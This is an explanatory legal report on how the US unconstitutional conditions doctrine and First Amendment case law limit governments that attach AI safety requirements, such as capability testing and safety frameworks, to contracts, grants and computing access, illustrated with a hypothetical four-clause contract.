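# Requiring AI safety practices as a condition of government contracts, grants and computing access: the constitutional limits in the United States

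## What a funding condition is and when it raises a free speech question

A funding condition is a duty that a company or person accepts in return for a government contract, grant, tax benefit or access to public resources. Governments in the United States buy artificial intelligence, fund research on it and, on a smaller scale, lend out the computers used to build it, which gives officials some influence over how AI developers behave. For example, an agency can make testing for dangerous capabilities a term of a contract that a developer may turn down, whereas a legislature can order every developer to do the same testing.

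Funding conditions are common and mostly lawful. But under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it does not have to offer the benefit. For AI developers, the right at stake is mainly freedom of speech, because much of what governments want from them consists of words, such as a published safety plan or a report of test results.

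### Mandates and conditions

A funding condition binds only those who accept the benefit it is attached to, while a mandate binds everyone it describes. California's SB 53 is a mandate. It requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how the developer tests for and handles severe risks from its models, whether or not the developer has ever sold anything to the State of California. A developer that objects to a funding condition can avoid it by giving up the deal.

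The Supreme Court has long compared federal funding to a contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026). The recipient must accept the terms knowingly and voluntarily. The Court applied this rule in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), where a prisoner sued two prison officials personally for damages under a federal statute that protects religious exercise in federally funded prisons. The Court held that Congress could not make the officials pay, because their employer had accepted the funds and the statute's terms but they had not.

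A condition can cover more than how the recipient spends the money. Congress withheld some highway funds from states that would not adopt a drinking age of 21, and it required libraries that received help with internet access to install filtering software. The Supreme Court upheld both conditions. The limits on conditions are loose for a company. The terms must be clear in advance and reasonably related to the program, and an agency that writes the condition itself needs authority from Congress. States can also object that an offer is so large that it amounts to coercion, but the Court has struck down a condition on that ground only once, in 2012, and at least one federal court has questioned whether private parties can raise the objection. So a developer gains little by arguing that it depends on government business. Unless it can challenge the agency's authority or the clarity of the terms,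 it needs to rely on a specific constitutional right, usually one under the First Amendment.

This report covers three kinds of government benefit. In a contract, the government pays for a product or service it will use. In a grant, it funds someone else's work, often research. Public computing access is time on machines that the government owns or pays for, which is very valuable to university groups and small firms that cannot afford their own.

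Contracts matter most to the large developers, which already sell to the federal government. An agency can make a safety practice a minimum requirement for bidders or score bidders higher for it, and Tillipman (2026) warns in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that a scoring advantage can become a requirement. A contractor that builds a service on another company's model also has good reason to pass its own duties down to that company, which may have no contract with the government. The Miami Herald reported that in May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to review larger developers' upcoming models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, and to make passing the review a condition of eligibility for government contracts.

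Legislators have a legal reason to prefer a funding condition to a mandate. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. Companies have begun to sue. Elon Musk's xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on, but he cautioned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed. xAI appealed. It also sued Colorado over a different AI law, SB 24-205. NetChoice, a technology trade association, praised that suit and calls the law's duties unconstitutional mandates on editorial discretion.

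A funding condition changes the free speech argument because the developer agreed to it. Hughes (2025) wrote in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, about a federal order against "woke AI", that government cannot outlaw a kind of speech it dislikes but may send a message through its spending. The R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* draws the same distinction between government as regulator and government as buyer, and warns that vague purchasing terms let governments use their buying power to influence how companies handle questions of ideology.

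Free speech law is only one reason funding conditions appeal to the government. Agencies can change contract terms without waiting for a statute, and Tillipman points out that opponents who can stop a visible regulation have a much harder time stopping requirements scattered over thousands of solicitations and contract clauses.

### How courts review direct rules on speech

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), the government may impose a duty as a condition of a benefit if it could constitutionally impose that duty directly. A court can therefore first ask whether a law ordering everyone to comply would be valid. If it would, the free speech challenge to the condition fails, and the court doesn't need to consider whether offering a benefit changes the analysis.

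Whether the order would be valid depends on what it regulates. Laws that single out speech for its content generally face strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Content-neutral rules and most limits on commercial speech, such as advertising, face intermediate scrutiny, a still demanding test that more laws survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) outlines these standards, and later cases have not changed them.

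Courts are most hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which government treats speakers differently because of the opinion they express. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let them assist a client's gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, objected that the law allowed her to express one view to her clients and forbade the other. Eight justices agreed with her and sent the case back for a more demanding review than the lower courts had given it. Colorado had defended the law as a rule about medical treatment, but the majority held that a court must look at whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand, whatever the state calls it.

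Government can also violate the First Amendment by making people speak. An order to say something particular dictates the content of speech, so courts again apply strict scrutiny by default. Businesses get less protection when the order covers plain facts about what they sell. Under the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, government may require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if it reasonably relates to a substantial government interest and does not unduly burden the business.

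Whether the lenient test applies depends largely on the word "uncontroversial", and Sokhansanj and Arnold show that its meaning has become unsettled. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In the AB 2013 case, Judge Bernal suggested that the training-data summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside misleading advertising.

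Rules on conduct are the easiest to defend, because a law that regulates what people do and only incidentally affects speech gets light First Amendment review or none. In *Chiles* the Supreme Court, repeating an example from an earlier case, said that a city that bans outdoor fires may apply the ban to someone who burns a flag in protest, because it would forbid the fire whatever its message. But the rule must actually operate on conduct. California prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace when he had only worn a jacket with a crude anti-draft slogan, and the Court treated the prosecution as punishment for speech.

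### The puzzle of conditional benefits

No agency has to buy a developer's chatbot, but that does not let it buy on any terms it likes. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court said that even though a person may have no right to a benefit, and government may deny it for any number of reasons, "there are some reasons upon which the government may ...", including the person's protected speech. Otherwise government could use benefits to get results that it could not order outright. Courts have acted on this concern in cases about tax exemptions, unemployment benefits, welfare payments and public jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campus Protests, Federal Funding, and the First Amendment* (2024).

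But the Supreme Court also says that a party who objects to the terms of federal money should generally decline the money. The two statements appear in neighboring paragraphs of its decision in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013).

A developer must consent to a funding condition, but even when it was free to refuse, its consent does not settle whether the condition violates the First Amendment. Hamburger (2012), in the *Virginia Law Review*, calls consent the standard solution to a problem that lawyers consider very hard, and rejects it, arguing that a recipient's consent cannot give the government a power that the Constitution withholds. The Court's position is less sweeping. In *Landor*, it described consent as a requirement that applies in addition to the other limits on funding conditions, including the rule that they may not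 violate a separate constitutional provision.

Courts mostly ask whether a condition limits speech inside the funded program or outside it. The government may decide what its money pays for, even when it pays for speech, so the Court upheld limits on abortion counseling in federally funded family planning projects in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). The government may not use the money to control what recipients say on their own time and with their own funds, which is why the groups in *Alliance for Open Society* did not have to adopt a policy against prostitution. For contracts, the Free Speech Center's *Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine* describes a similar test, under which courts uphold a restriction on speech if the contractor could not perform the work effectively without it. For example, the CIA can make its officers accept limits on talking about classified information, but a city cannot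 hire a police officer on the condition that the officer never criticizes the mayor off duty.

Those are easy cases. Others are harder because the government describes its own program and can do so broadly enough to cover almost any condition. The Court has said that it will not always accept such redefinitions, but it has given no formula for identifying them. Scholars have complained about this for decades. *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Constitutional Text*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, says that the case law lacks a coherent account of when and why a conditional offer violates the Constitution.

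### Four clauses in one contract

Suppose that a developer agrees to sell a chatbot to a federal agency, and that the agency's contract contains four safety clauses:

- Clause A. The developer shall test the model sold under this contract for dangerous capabilities before delivering it.
- Clause B. The developer shall protect the weights of the model sold under this contract from theft.
- Clause C. The developer shall report the results of the tests under Clause A to the agency, and shall publish a safety framework that covers all of the developer's models.
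- Clause D. The developer shall adopt a policy stating that advanced AI should be regulated.

Here, "dangerous capabilities" means the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack or building a weapon of mass destruction. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Clauses A and B require the developer to do something, and they concern only the model the agency is buying. Clause C requires a test report and a safety framework. The report covers that same model and goes to the agency. The framework goes to the public and covers every model the company makes, including ones the agency will never use. Clause D requires the company to take a position on a political question and does not concern its models or security.

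Most of this has a counterpart in real policy. Clause A resembles the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, except that under Clause A the developer runs the tests. SB 53 already mandates a framework similar to the one in Clause C. Clause D is invented, though its form follows the anti-prostitution policy in *Alliance for Open Society*.

The developer can refuse the contract and still sell to everyone else. If it signs and then breaks a clause, the agency can end the contract. If it falsely states that it has complied, it may also be liable under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. The same clauses could appear in a grant agreement or in the terms for using a public supercomputer, but they would have to refer to the model developed with the grant or trained on the machine instead of the model sold. For a small company with a single model,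 the clauses may then cover everything it makes.

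## From loyalty oaths to Rust v. Sullivan, 1958 to 1991

In 1954 California added an oath to the form veterans used to claim a property tax exemption. Applicants had to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign enemy in wartime. Two veterans of the Second World War struck the oath from their forms, and the local assessors denied them the exemption for that reason alone. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 for the veterans.

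The tax officials argued that an exemption is a privilege, so withholding it could not infringe anyone's speech. Justice William Brennan answered that denying people an exemption because of what they say penalizes their speech, and that the "deterrent effect is the same as if the State were to fine them".

The holding was narrower than that sentence. California's highest court had read the law as covering only speech that the state could punish as a crime, and Brennan assumed, without deciding, that the state could deny exemptions to people who engaged in it. He objected to the procedure, which made veterans prove that their speech was lawful. People who carry that burden will be overly cautious and give up some speech that the Constitution protects. Brennan also distinguished the loyalty oaths that the Court had earlier upheld for public employees and union officers. Those oaths kept people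 out of positions they might abuse, he reasoned, but denying a veteran a tax exemption did not remove him from any position, so California could only be punishing him.

Justice Tom Clark dissented. He wrote that the veterans could say what they liked and California would take no action against them under its tax law. In his view, the state was only declining to subsidize people who advocated its violent overthrow.

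In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Court turned Brennan's reasoning into a general rule. Robert Sindermann taught government at Odessa Junior College, a public college in Texas, on a series of one-year contracts. He became president of a state teachers' association, testified before the legislature and supported making Odessa a four-year college, which its regents opposed. In 1969 the regents let his contract lapse. They accused him of insubordination, and he said they were punishing him for criticizing them in public. Nothing in his contract had told him to keep quiet, so he brought what lawyers now call a retaliation claim, which alleges that government punished someone for protected speech, rather than a claim that a condition is itself unlawful.

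All eight justices who took part agreed that Sindermann could pursue his speech claim even though he had no right to a new contract. They sent the case back for a trial on the regents' motive, without finding that the regents had broken the law. To support the rule, Justice Potter Stewart quoted a line from *Speiser* about results that the state "could not command directly". Brennan had written the line about the burden of proof, but Stewart applied it to benefits of every kind.

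Clark's subsidy argument was weak on the facts of the case, because a property tax exemption does not obviously pay for anyone's political advocacy. It is much stronger when the recipient would spend the public money on the speech itself.

### Charities that lobby and stations that editorialize

*Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983) was also about a tax benefit. A nonprofit that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code pays no income tax, and its donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may not do substantial lobbying. Taxation With Representation, a group that campaigned on tax policy, wanted to use deductible gifts to pay for lobbying.

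The Court unanimously ruled against the group. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a tax deduction is like a cash grant worth part of the gift, and that Congress had merely declined to spend public money on lobbying. The group could still collect deductible gifts for its other work if it split in two, as its predecessors had done. A section 501(c)(3) organization would publish and litigate, and a section 501(c)(4) organization would lobby. Both would be exempt from income tax, but donors could deduct only their gifts to the first.

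Justice Harry Blackmun, writing separately for himself and two other justices, argued that the restriction was constitutional only because the charity could lobby through a second organization. Without that option, a charity that lobbied would lose its tax-deductible gifts for everything it did, including work unrelated to lobbying. The tax authorities required only that the two organizations incorporate separately and keep adequate records. Blackmun warned that the law would be unconstitutional if the authorities tried to limit the charity's control over its lobbying affiliate, because the charity would then be unable to express its own views through it.

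A year later the same reasoning won a majority in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984). Congress funded public radio and television stations through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, and stations that took these grants could not broadcast editorials, meaning statements of their management's own opinions. The Pacifica Foundation, which ran five radio stations, wanted to air editorials, and the Court struck down the ban by 5–4. Most of Brennan's opinion addressed whether the government could justify the ban as a regulation of broadcasting, and he concluded that it restricted far more speech than the government's aims required. He rejected in a few paragraphs the argument that Congress was simply refusing to subsidize editorials, which the government had not raised in the trial court.

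In those paragraphs Brennan relied on the lack of an affiliate. A station that received only 1 percent of its income from the grants could not editorialize at all, even with private money. If Congress let stations set up affiliates that editorialized with nonfederal funds, he wrote, the law "would plainly be valid", and the affiliates could even use the stations' facilities. The two cases came out differently because a charity that moved its lobbying into an affiliate lost only the subsidy for lobbying, while a station that aired one editorial risked the grant that supported all its other programs.

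Rehnquist, now in dissent, objected that this ignored economic reality. The grants paid for salaries, training and equipment, which benefit every program a station makes, including its editorials. He saw no meaningful way to separate the costs, so in his view Congress could keep public money out of editorials only by banning them at funded stations. The objection has force against Brennan's own solution, because an affiliate that borrows the studio uses equipment the grant helped buy. The majority was willing to accept that much indirect subsidy to leave stations a way to speak.

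### Penalty or refusal to subsidize

By then the Court distinguished between penalizing speech and refusing to subsidize it. If government makes people worse off for exercising a right, the condition is a penalty and will probably be struck down, but if it only declines to pay for the exercise, the condition will probably be upheld. Blackmun's opinion in *Regan* illustrates the difference most clearly, using the Court's abortion funding cases. Government could refuse to pay for a poor woman's abortion, but it probably could not cut off all her welfare benefits because she had one.

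Many conditions are harder to classify because a court can call someone worse off only by comparison with some other situation, called the baseline.

Suppose a public station has a budget of $1 million a year, including a $250,000 federal grant, and spends $20,000 a year on editorials. Congress then bars grants to stations that editorialize. If the station keeps its editorials, it has $750,000 left. It would have the same amount if Congress had never funded broadcasting, so on that baseline it has lost nothing and Congress has merely refused a subsidy. But an identical station that doesn't editorialize has $1 million. Against that baseline, editorializing costs $250,000, and the rule works like a fine of that size.

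With an affiliate, the station loses federal support only for its editorials. Congress could avoid funding the editorials by withholding $20,000, or a little more if Rehnquist was right about shared costs. The remaining $230,000 or so supports programs that Congress was happy to fund. An affiliate lets the station keep the whole grant and raise $20,000 privately for the editorials.

Legal scholars spent much of the 1980s arguing over which baseline to use and whether courts needed one. Kreimer's *Allocational Sanctions* (1984) proposed three. A court could ask whether the recipient had the benefit before (history), how government treats similar people who do not exercise the right (equality), or what government would do if it could not impose the condition (prediction). A station that had received grants for years would have a good case under history and equality, but prediction might favor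 the government. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *League of Women Voters*, thought Congress so opposed to editorials by funded stations that the serious question was whether the funding could survive without the ban. If Congress would have canceled the grants without the ban, then the ban deprived Pacifica of nothing it would otherwise have had.

Richard Epstein, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1988, focused more on why a recipient's consent to a condition should not be enough to make it valid. He stressed that government often has monopoly power over what it offers, and that it can use bargains with individuals to shift wealth or advantage from one group to another. He saw the doctrine as an imperfect check on that power.

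Kathleen Sullivan argued in the same journal in 1989 that courts should stop asking whether a condition coerces each recipient. Conditions can shift power from citizens to government even when every recipient is glad to accept them, and they can divide people who keep their rights from people who must give them up to get benefits. She favored strict review of conditions that press people to use an important liberty in the way government prefers.

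Cass Sunstein went further in a 1990 *Boston University Law Review* article, calling the doctrine an anachronism. He thought it treated a world without public programs as the natural starting point, even though law and government shape that world too. He argued that courts should instead ask, right by right, whether government has a good enough reason for the burden it imposes. This avoids the search for a neutral baseline, but it leaves judges to decide which reasons are good enough, and government lawyers drafting a condition would find those decisions hard to predict.

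The Court adopted none of these theories, and litigants kept arguing over whether a rule was a penalty or the end of a subsidy. The Justice Department's brief in *American Society of Association Executives v. United States* describes a later dispute over tax rules for lobbying expenses. The association called the rules a penalty, but the district court held that they only ended a subsidy.

### Rust v. Sullivan

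Congress passed Title X of the Public Health Service Act in 1970 to pay for family planning services. It forbids using its funds "in programs where abortion is a method of family planning". For 18 years the responsible department read this as a ban on performing abortions and did not restrict what clinics told their patients. In 1988 the Department of Health and Human Services issued much stricter rules, which the Court considered in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991).

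Under the new rules, a Title X project could not counsel patients about abortion as a method of family planning or refer them to an abortion provider, even on request. It had to refer every pregnant patient for prenatal care and give her a list of providers, which could not include any whose principal business was abortion. If a patient asked about abortion, staff could reply that the project did not consider it an appropriate method of family planning. The rules also barred projects from advocating abortion through lobbying, lawsuits, speakers or dues to advocacy groups.

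An organization that did any of these things elsewhere had to keep its Title X project physically and financially separate from them, and separate accounts were not enough. The department would judge each case by factors such as whether the project had its own staff and records and how far its premises were from the prohibited activities.

Clinics and doctors sued before the department had applied the rules to anyone. This made their suit a facial challenge, so they had to show that the rules had no valid application. They lost 5–4. Rehnquist, by then chief justice, first held that the department had authority to issue the rules, deferring to its reading of the statute because the statute was ambiguous. The Court abandoned that form of deference in 2024, so an agency relying on an ambiguous statute today would have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one.

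On free speech, Rehnquist wrote that when the government sets up a program, "it is entitled to define the limits of that program". When Congress created the National Endowment for Democracy to promote democratic government abroad, for example, it did not also have to fund the promotion of communism or fascism. Title X paid for services before pregnancy, so a project doctor who counseled a patient on abortion was stepping outside the program, as was one who offered prenatal care. On his account, the government was choosing between activities rather than taking sides between opinions.

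The clinics relied on *Perry* and *League of Women Voters*. Rehnquist replied that the rules restricted the funded project but not the recipient. An organization with a Title X grant could still perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights through separate programs. The Court's unconstitutional conditions cases, he wrote, involved conditions on the recipient that reached its conduct outside the funded program. The affiliate solution had become a general test, on terms more favorable to government. A clinic might need a second set of rooms and staff, whereas a charity that wanted to lobby had needed only a second corporation and good records.

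Title X also required recipients to put some of their own money into the project, and the speech rules covered that money too. The clinics called this a penalty on privately funded speech. Rehnquist answered that they had agreed to the rules by taking the grant and could avoid them by declining it. They also remained free to spend other private money on abortion services and advocacy outside the project.

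Rehnquist put some limits on the holding. The government cannot control speech in a public park merely because it owns the park, and it has less power to attach speech conditions to university funding. He left open whether the doctor-patient relationship deserves similar protection, because he thought these rules did not intrude on it much. They did not require doctors to present as their own any opinion they did not hold, and they let doctors tell patients that abortion was beyond the program's scope. Ten years later, in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez*, the Court explained *Rust* as a decision about government speech, meaning the government's own expression.

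Three of the four dissenters, Blackmun, Thurgood Marshall and Stevens, would have held that the rules violated the First Amendment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have rejected the rules without deciding the constitutional question, because they raised serious constitutional doubts and the statute did not require them.

Blackmun objected mainly that the rules discriminated by viewpoint. They barred a project from promoting abortion but not from arguing against it, and they required staff to steer pregnant patients toward prenatal care. He did not believe that the government was merely confining the program to services before pregnancy, since projects could also screen for breast cancer and treat sexually transmitted diseases. The majority opinion is weakest on viewpoint discrimination. In *League of Women Voters* the Court had struck down a ban on all editorials, whatever their viewpoint,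 and Rehnquist had defended the ban partly because it was neutral. In *Rust* he upheld rules that restricted advocacy on one side of a public controversy, and he could call them neutral only by treating abortion counseling as a different activity from the rest of the clinic's work.

Blackmun also rejected the idea that staff had no complaint because they could speak freely after work. The Court had protected public employees against some restrictions that applied only on the job, by weighing the employee's interest in speaking against the government's reasons for restricting the speech. If freedom outside work were always enough, he argued, the government could impose any speech restriction it liked in a workplace it funded.

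The two sides also used different baselines. Rehnquist compared a Title X patient's position with what it would have been if Congress had never created the program, and concluded that she was no worse off. Blackmun thought that patients would hear the clinic's scripted answer as medical advice, and that some would be delayed until a safe and lawful abortion was no longer available. He compared the government to a rescuer, who may have no duty to help a stranger but must not leave the stranger worse off. Rehnquist's baseline is very generous to the government, because a restricted program rarely leaves people worse off than no program would. Under his opinion, recipients' main protection is the separate rule that they must remain free outside the project.

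### A clause about the product being bought

Under *Rust* alone, the duties to test the model (Clause A of the example contract) and report the results to the agency (Clause C) are easy to defend. The agency may decide what its money buys, including a tested model and evidence of the testing. The report is speech, but it is part of what the agency is paying for. The developer may still sell other models without testing them and say whatever it likes about AI safety. Arguing that it built the model with its own money would help it little, because the clinics' own contributions in *Rust* were also subject to the rules once they went into the project.

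A developer may have more trouble than a clinic separating what it sells to the agency from what it sells to the public. A clinic could open a second office, but a company that sells both the same model cannot test only the agency's copy. To keep an untested product on the market, it would have to maintain another model or version, which could be expensive. Rehnquist accepted that separation burdens recipients, but he did not say what burden would be too great. He had little evidence on the point because no clinic had yet tried to comply.

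## Contractors, legal aid lawyers and law schools, 1996 to 2006

Five years after *Rust*, in which clinics objected to the terms of a grant, the Court heard the case of a contractor who did not dispute the terms of his contract but had lost it. The contractor, Umbehr, hauled trash for six of the seven cities in Wabaunsee County, Kansas, from 1985 to 1991. His exclusive contract renewed every year unless one side gave notice. He criticized the county's three commissioners, at their meetings and in local newspapers, over landfill fees, mismanaged money and breaches of the state's open meetings law. In 1991 the commissioners voted 2–1 to end the contract, and he sued the two who had voted against him.

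The trial court held that an independent contractor, unlike a public employee, had no First Amendment protection against this. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. The county wanted contractors to have no protection, while Umbehr, supported by the federal government, wanted strict scrutiny whenever officials punish a contractor's political speech. Justice O'Connor took a middle position and applied Pickering balancing, which courts already used for public employees. That test, named after a 1968 case about a school board that fired a teacher for a letter to a newspaper, weighs a worker's speech against the government's interests as an employer. For contractors, O'Connor replaced those interests with the government's interests as a buyer.

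The contractor must first prove that officials ended the contract because of its speech on a matter of public concern. Showing that the criticism came before the termination is not enough. If the contractor proves this motive, the government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, given what officials knew and their policies at the time. It can also win by showing that its legitimate interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking, and judges must defer to its reasonable view of those interests. If the government fails on both points, the court considers what the contractor actually lost when deciding on a remedy. Umbehr, for example, had since signed new contracts with five of his six cities.

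Suppose that a developer carries out the testing in Clause A on time, but its chief executive tells a newspaper that the tests are a waste of money, and the agency cancels the contract. If the developer proves that the remark was the reason, the agency must show that it would have canceled anyway, perhaps because the chatbot worked badly, or that the remark gave it good grounds to doubt that the company would test honestly. *Umbehr* does not protect a developer that refuses to test, because the agency would be canceling over work the developer failed to do. Federal judge Rita Lin used the *Umbehr* test in 2026 in the AI developer Anthropic's litigation against the Department of War.

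On the same day and by the same vote, the Supreme Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. Northlake*. Police in Northlake, Illinois, called towing companies in turn from a list that had included O'Hare since 1965. The city dropped the company after its owner refused to contribute to the mayor's reelection campaign and displayed the opponent's posters. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that when officials punish political allegiance, as opposed to particular statements, courts ask only whether the allegiance is a reasonable requirement for the work. If a case involves both allegiance and statements, courts use the balancing test. Northlake had offered no reason except the owner's politics.

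Some lower courts had thought that contractors needed less protection than employees because they depend less on government. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar point in a dissent joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, writing that a contractor is usually a corporation and that a lost contract is rarely its whole business. Kennedy replied that some public employees could find other work too, and that courts should not have to measure how far government dominates each market. Under his reasoning, large AI developers are protected even though losing one federal contract might barely affect them.

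Both cases concerned businesses that already had a business relationship with the government. O'Connor said the Court was not deciding whether bidders and applicants without such a relationship could sue, and Kennedy stressed that O'Hare had good reason to expect to stay on the list. *Umbehr* therefore does not settle whether a start-up can sue if an agency turns it down because its founder campaigns against AI regulation. The start-up could argue from the broader rule in *Perry* that government may not deny a benefit because of protected speech. The position of a company that holds one contract and bids for a different one is also uncertain.

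Even with a right to sue, a rejected bidder would struggle to prove its case. Kennedy listed many lawful reasons for choosing one firm over another, such as keeping a reliable supplier or trying a new one, and an agency with several bidders can usually point to at least one of them.

### Choosing among artists

Applicants for arts grants also compete for limited money, and the agency has to judge the content of their work. A federal statute, as amended in 1990, directed the National Endowment for the Arts to judge applications by artistic excellence and merit, "taking into consideration general standards of decency and respect" for the public's diverse beliefs. Karen Finley and three other performance artists challenged the clause. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld it 8–1.

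O'Connor, writing for six justices, read the clause as requiring the agency to consider decency and respect without forbidding it to fund any particular kind of art. She reasoned that an agency that must reject most applicants has to choose by content, and that the government may award competitive grants using criteria it could not write into a criminal law. But she warned that the case would be different if the agency used subjective criteria to penalize viewpoints it disliked. Scalia and Thomas would have upheld even a clause that discriminated by viewpoint. As the legal journalist Taylor recounts, they thought artists remained free to shock the public and had lost only the satisfaction of making the public pay for it. Only Justice David Souter would have struck the clause down.

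Bloom (1999) complained in the *Washington University Law Quarterly* that the Court had made a messy area of First Amendment law messier. The criticism is fair, because O'Connor upheld the clause by reading it as weak advice, and her opinion therefore offers little guidance about a criterion that decides who gets the money.

An agency that scores bidders instead of imposing a flat requirement can still use *Finley*. If it gives extra points for thorough testing or good security, it can cite O'Connor on the freedom government needs when it picks among competitors. A developer would rely on her warning if the points went to companies that shared the administration's opinions about AI.

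### Lawyers who could not question the law

In 1974 Congress created the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to local groups that give poor people free legal help in civil cases. From 1996 Congress barred the corporation from funding any group that took part in efforts to reform welfare law through lawsuits, lobbying or agency rulemaking. Lawyers at funded groups could still represent a person seeking benefits, provided the case did not challenge existing law.

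A funded lawyer could therefore argue that a welfare office had its facts wrong or had misread the statute, but not that the statute violated the Constitution or that a state statute conflicted with a federal one. If such an argument came up partway through a case, the lawyer had to withdraw. The corporation told the justices that if a judge asked a funded lawyer whether a statute raised a constitutional concern, the lawyer could not answer. The ban covered everything a funded group did, including work it paid for with other money.

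In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court voted 5–4 to strike down the bar on challenging existing law. The government had relied on *Rust*, but Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that *Rust* was about government speech. He admitted that the *Rust* majority had not explicitly relied on that idea, but said the Court had since explained the decision that way. Government may choose its own message because voters can replace officials whose message they dislike. It may also hire private people to deliver that message, as Kennedy thought Congress had done with the doctors in Title X projects.

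A legal aid lawyer speaks for a private client with a claim against the government and does not deliver the government's message. The government has its own lawyer to answer the claim. Kennedy compared the program to the one in *Rosenberger* (1995), in which a public university that paid for student publications could not exclude one for its religious viewpoint. The government was paying for private speech in both programs, and it has less freedom to restrict private speech than to choose its own words.

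Kennedy also objected that Congress was using an existing medium, the lawsuit, and distorting how it usually works. Judges depend on lawyers to bring them every sound argument. If funded lawyers had to leave out a class of arguments, courts and the public would come to doubt that their clients had received full advice or a full hearing. He drew on cases about broadcasting and student newspapers, including *League of Women Voters*, in which the Court had considered how a medium normally operates before deciding whether a restriction on it was justified.

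The clients had no good alternative either. A patient in *Rust* could use the project's family planning services and ask someone else about abortion, but a welfare claimant whose lawyer withdrew lost help with the entire case, including the arguments Congress was willing to fund, and was unlikely to find another lawyer.

The government argued that the restriction merely defined the program as one for simple benefits claims. Kennedy replied that Congress cannot relabel every condition as a definition, "lest the First Amendment be reduced to a simple semantic exercise". He was most troubled that Congress had used this condition to protect its own laws from challenge in court.

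Scalia wrote for the four dissenters that *Rust* controlled the case. He argued that if a doctor's confidential advice to a patient was government speech, it is hard to imagine subsidized speech that is not, and that doctors owe duties to their patients just as lawyers do to their clients. He saw no viewpoint discrimination, because the corporation funded neither challenges to welfare law nor defenses of it. He found no precedent for a rule against distorting a medium, and noted that the Court had said in *League of Women Voters* that the ban on editorials would be constitutional if stations could editorialize through affiliates. The corporation's regulations already let legal aid groups set up affiliates. Scalia also argued that clients whose lawyers withdrew were no worse off than if Congress had never paid for legal aid, the baseline Rehnquist had used in *Rust*.

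Scalia was right that the majority gave *Rust* a new explanation. That explanation is unconvincing, because a patient who asks a doctor for advice does not expect to hear from the government. Kennedy's argument that the government was shielding its own laws from challenge is stronger. The Title X rules kept patients from hearing about a medical option, but the 1996 restriction also kept judges from hearing arguments that a law was invalid. Few funding conditions do anything similar, so *Velazquez* will rarely help later challengers if courts read it as resting mainly on this argument.

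*Velazquez* would help most against a clause that restricts criticism of the government. Suppose an agency pays university researchers to test AI models for dangerous capabilities but forbids them to report flaws in the models the agency uses. The researchers could argue that testing is worth little if they cannot report what they find, and that the agency is shielding itself from criticism. Clauses A to C contain no such restriction. They do require the developer to write a report and a framework in its own name, so after *Velazquez* an agency would struggle to defend Clause C as government speech, though the test report is still part of what the agency is buying. The agency could not save Clause D, the policy favoring regulation, by defining its program as buying AI from companies that favor regulation, because that would be the semantic exercise Kennedy warned about.

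### Filters in public libraries

Two years later the Court refused to extend *Velazquez* to libraries. The Children's Internet Protection Act required public libraries that accepted federal help with internet access to install software that blocks obscene images, child pornography and, for minors, images harmful to them. Libraries received $58.5 million in discounted internet service in the year to June 2002, and Congress appropriated more than $149 million in related grants for fiscal 2002. Filters mistakenly block some lawful pages, and a trial court had held that any library obeying the act would violate its patrons' First Amendment rights.

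The Court reversed in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), but no opinion won five votes. Rehnquist wrote for four justices that libraries have always chosen what to put on their shelves and generally left out pornography. He reasoned that Congress could reasonably ask for the same selectiveness online, because under *Rust* it may insist that its money be spent for its intended purpose. He said *Velazquez* did not apply because libraries, unlike legal aid lawyers, have no role that sets them against the government.

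Kennedy and Justice Stephen Breyer agreed only with the result. Kennedy found the government's statement decisive that a librarian would unblock a page or turn off the filter without significant delay when an adult asked. He wrote that if a library could not do that, its patrons could bring a new case. Breyer asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the act's aims, and also relied on how easily adults could get around the filter. The decision therefore supports filters that an adult can have switched off, but gives much less guidance on filters that nobody can switch off.

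Stevens objected in dissent that the condition required a library to put filters on all its computers even if it used the discount for only one. Rehnquist answered that a library could offer unfiltered access if it gave up the federal help.

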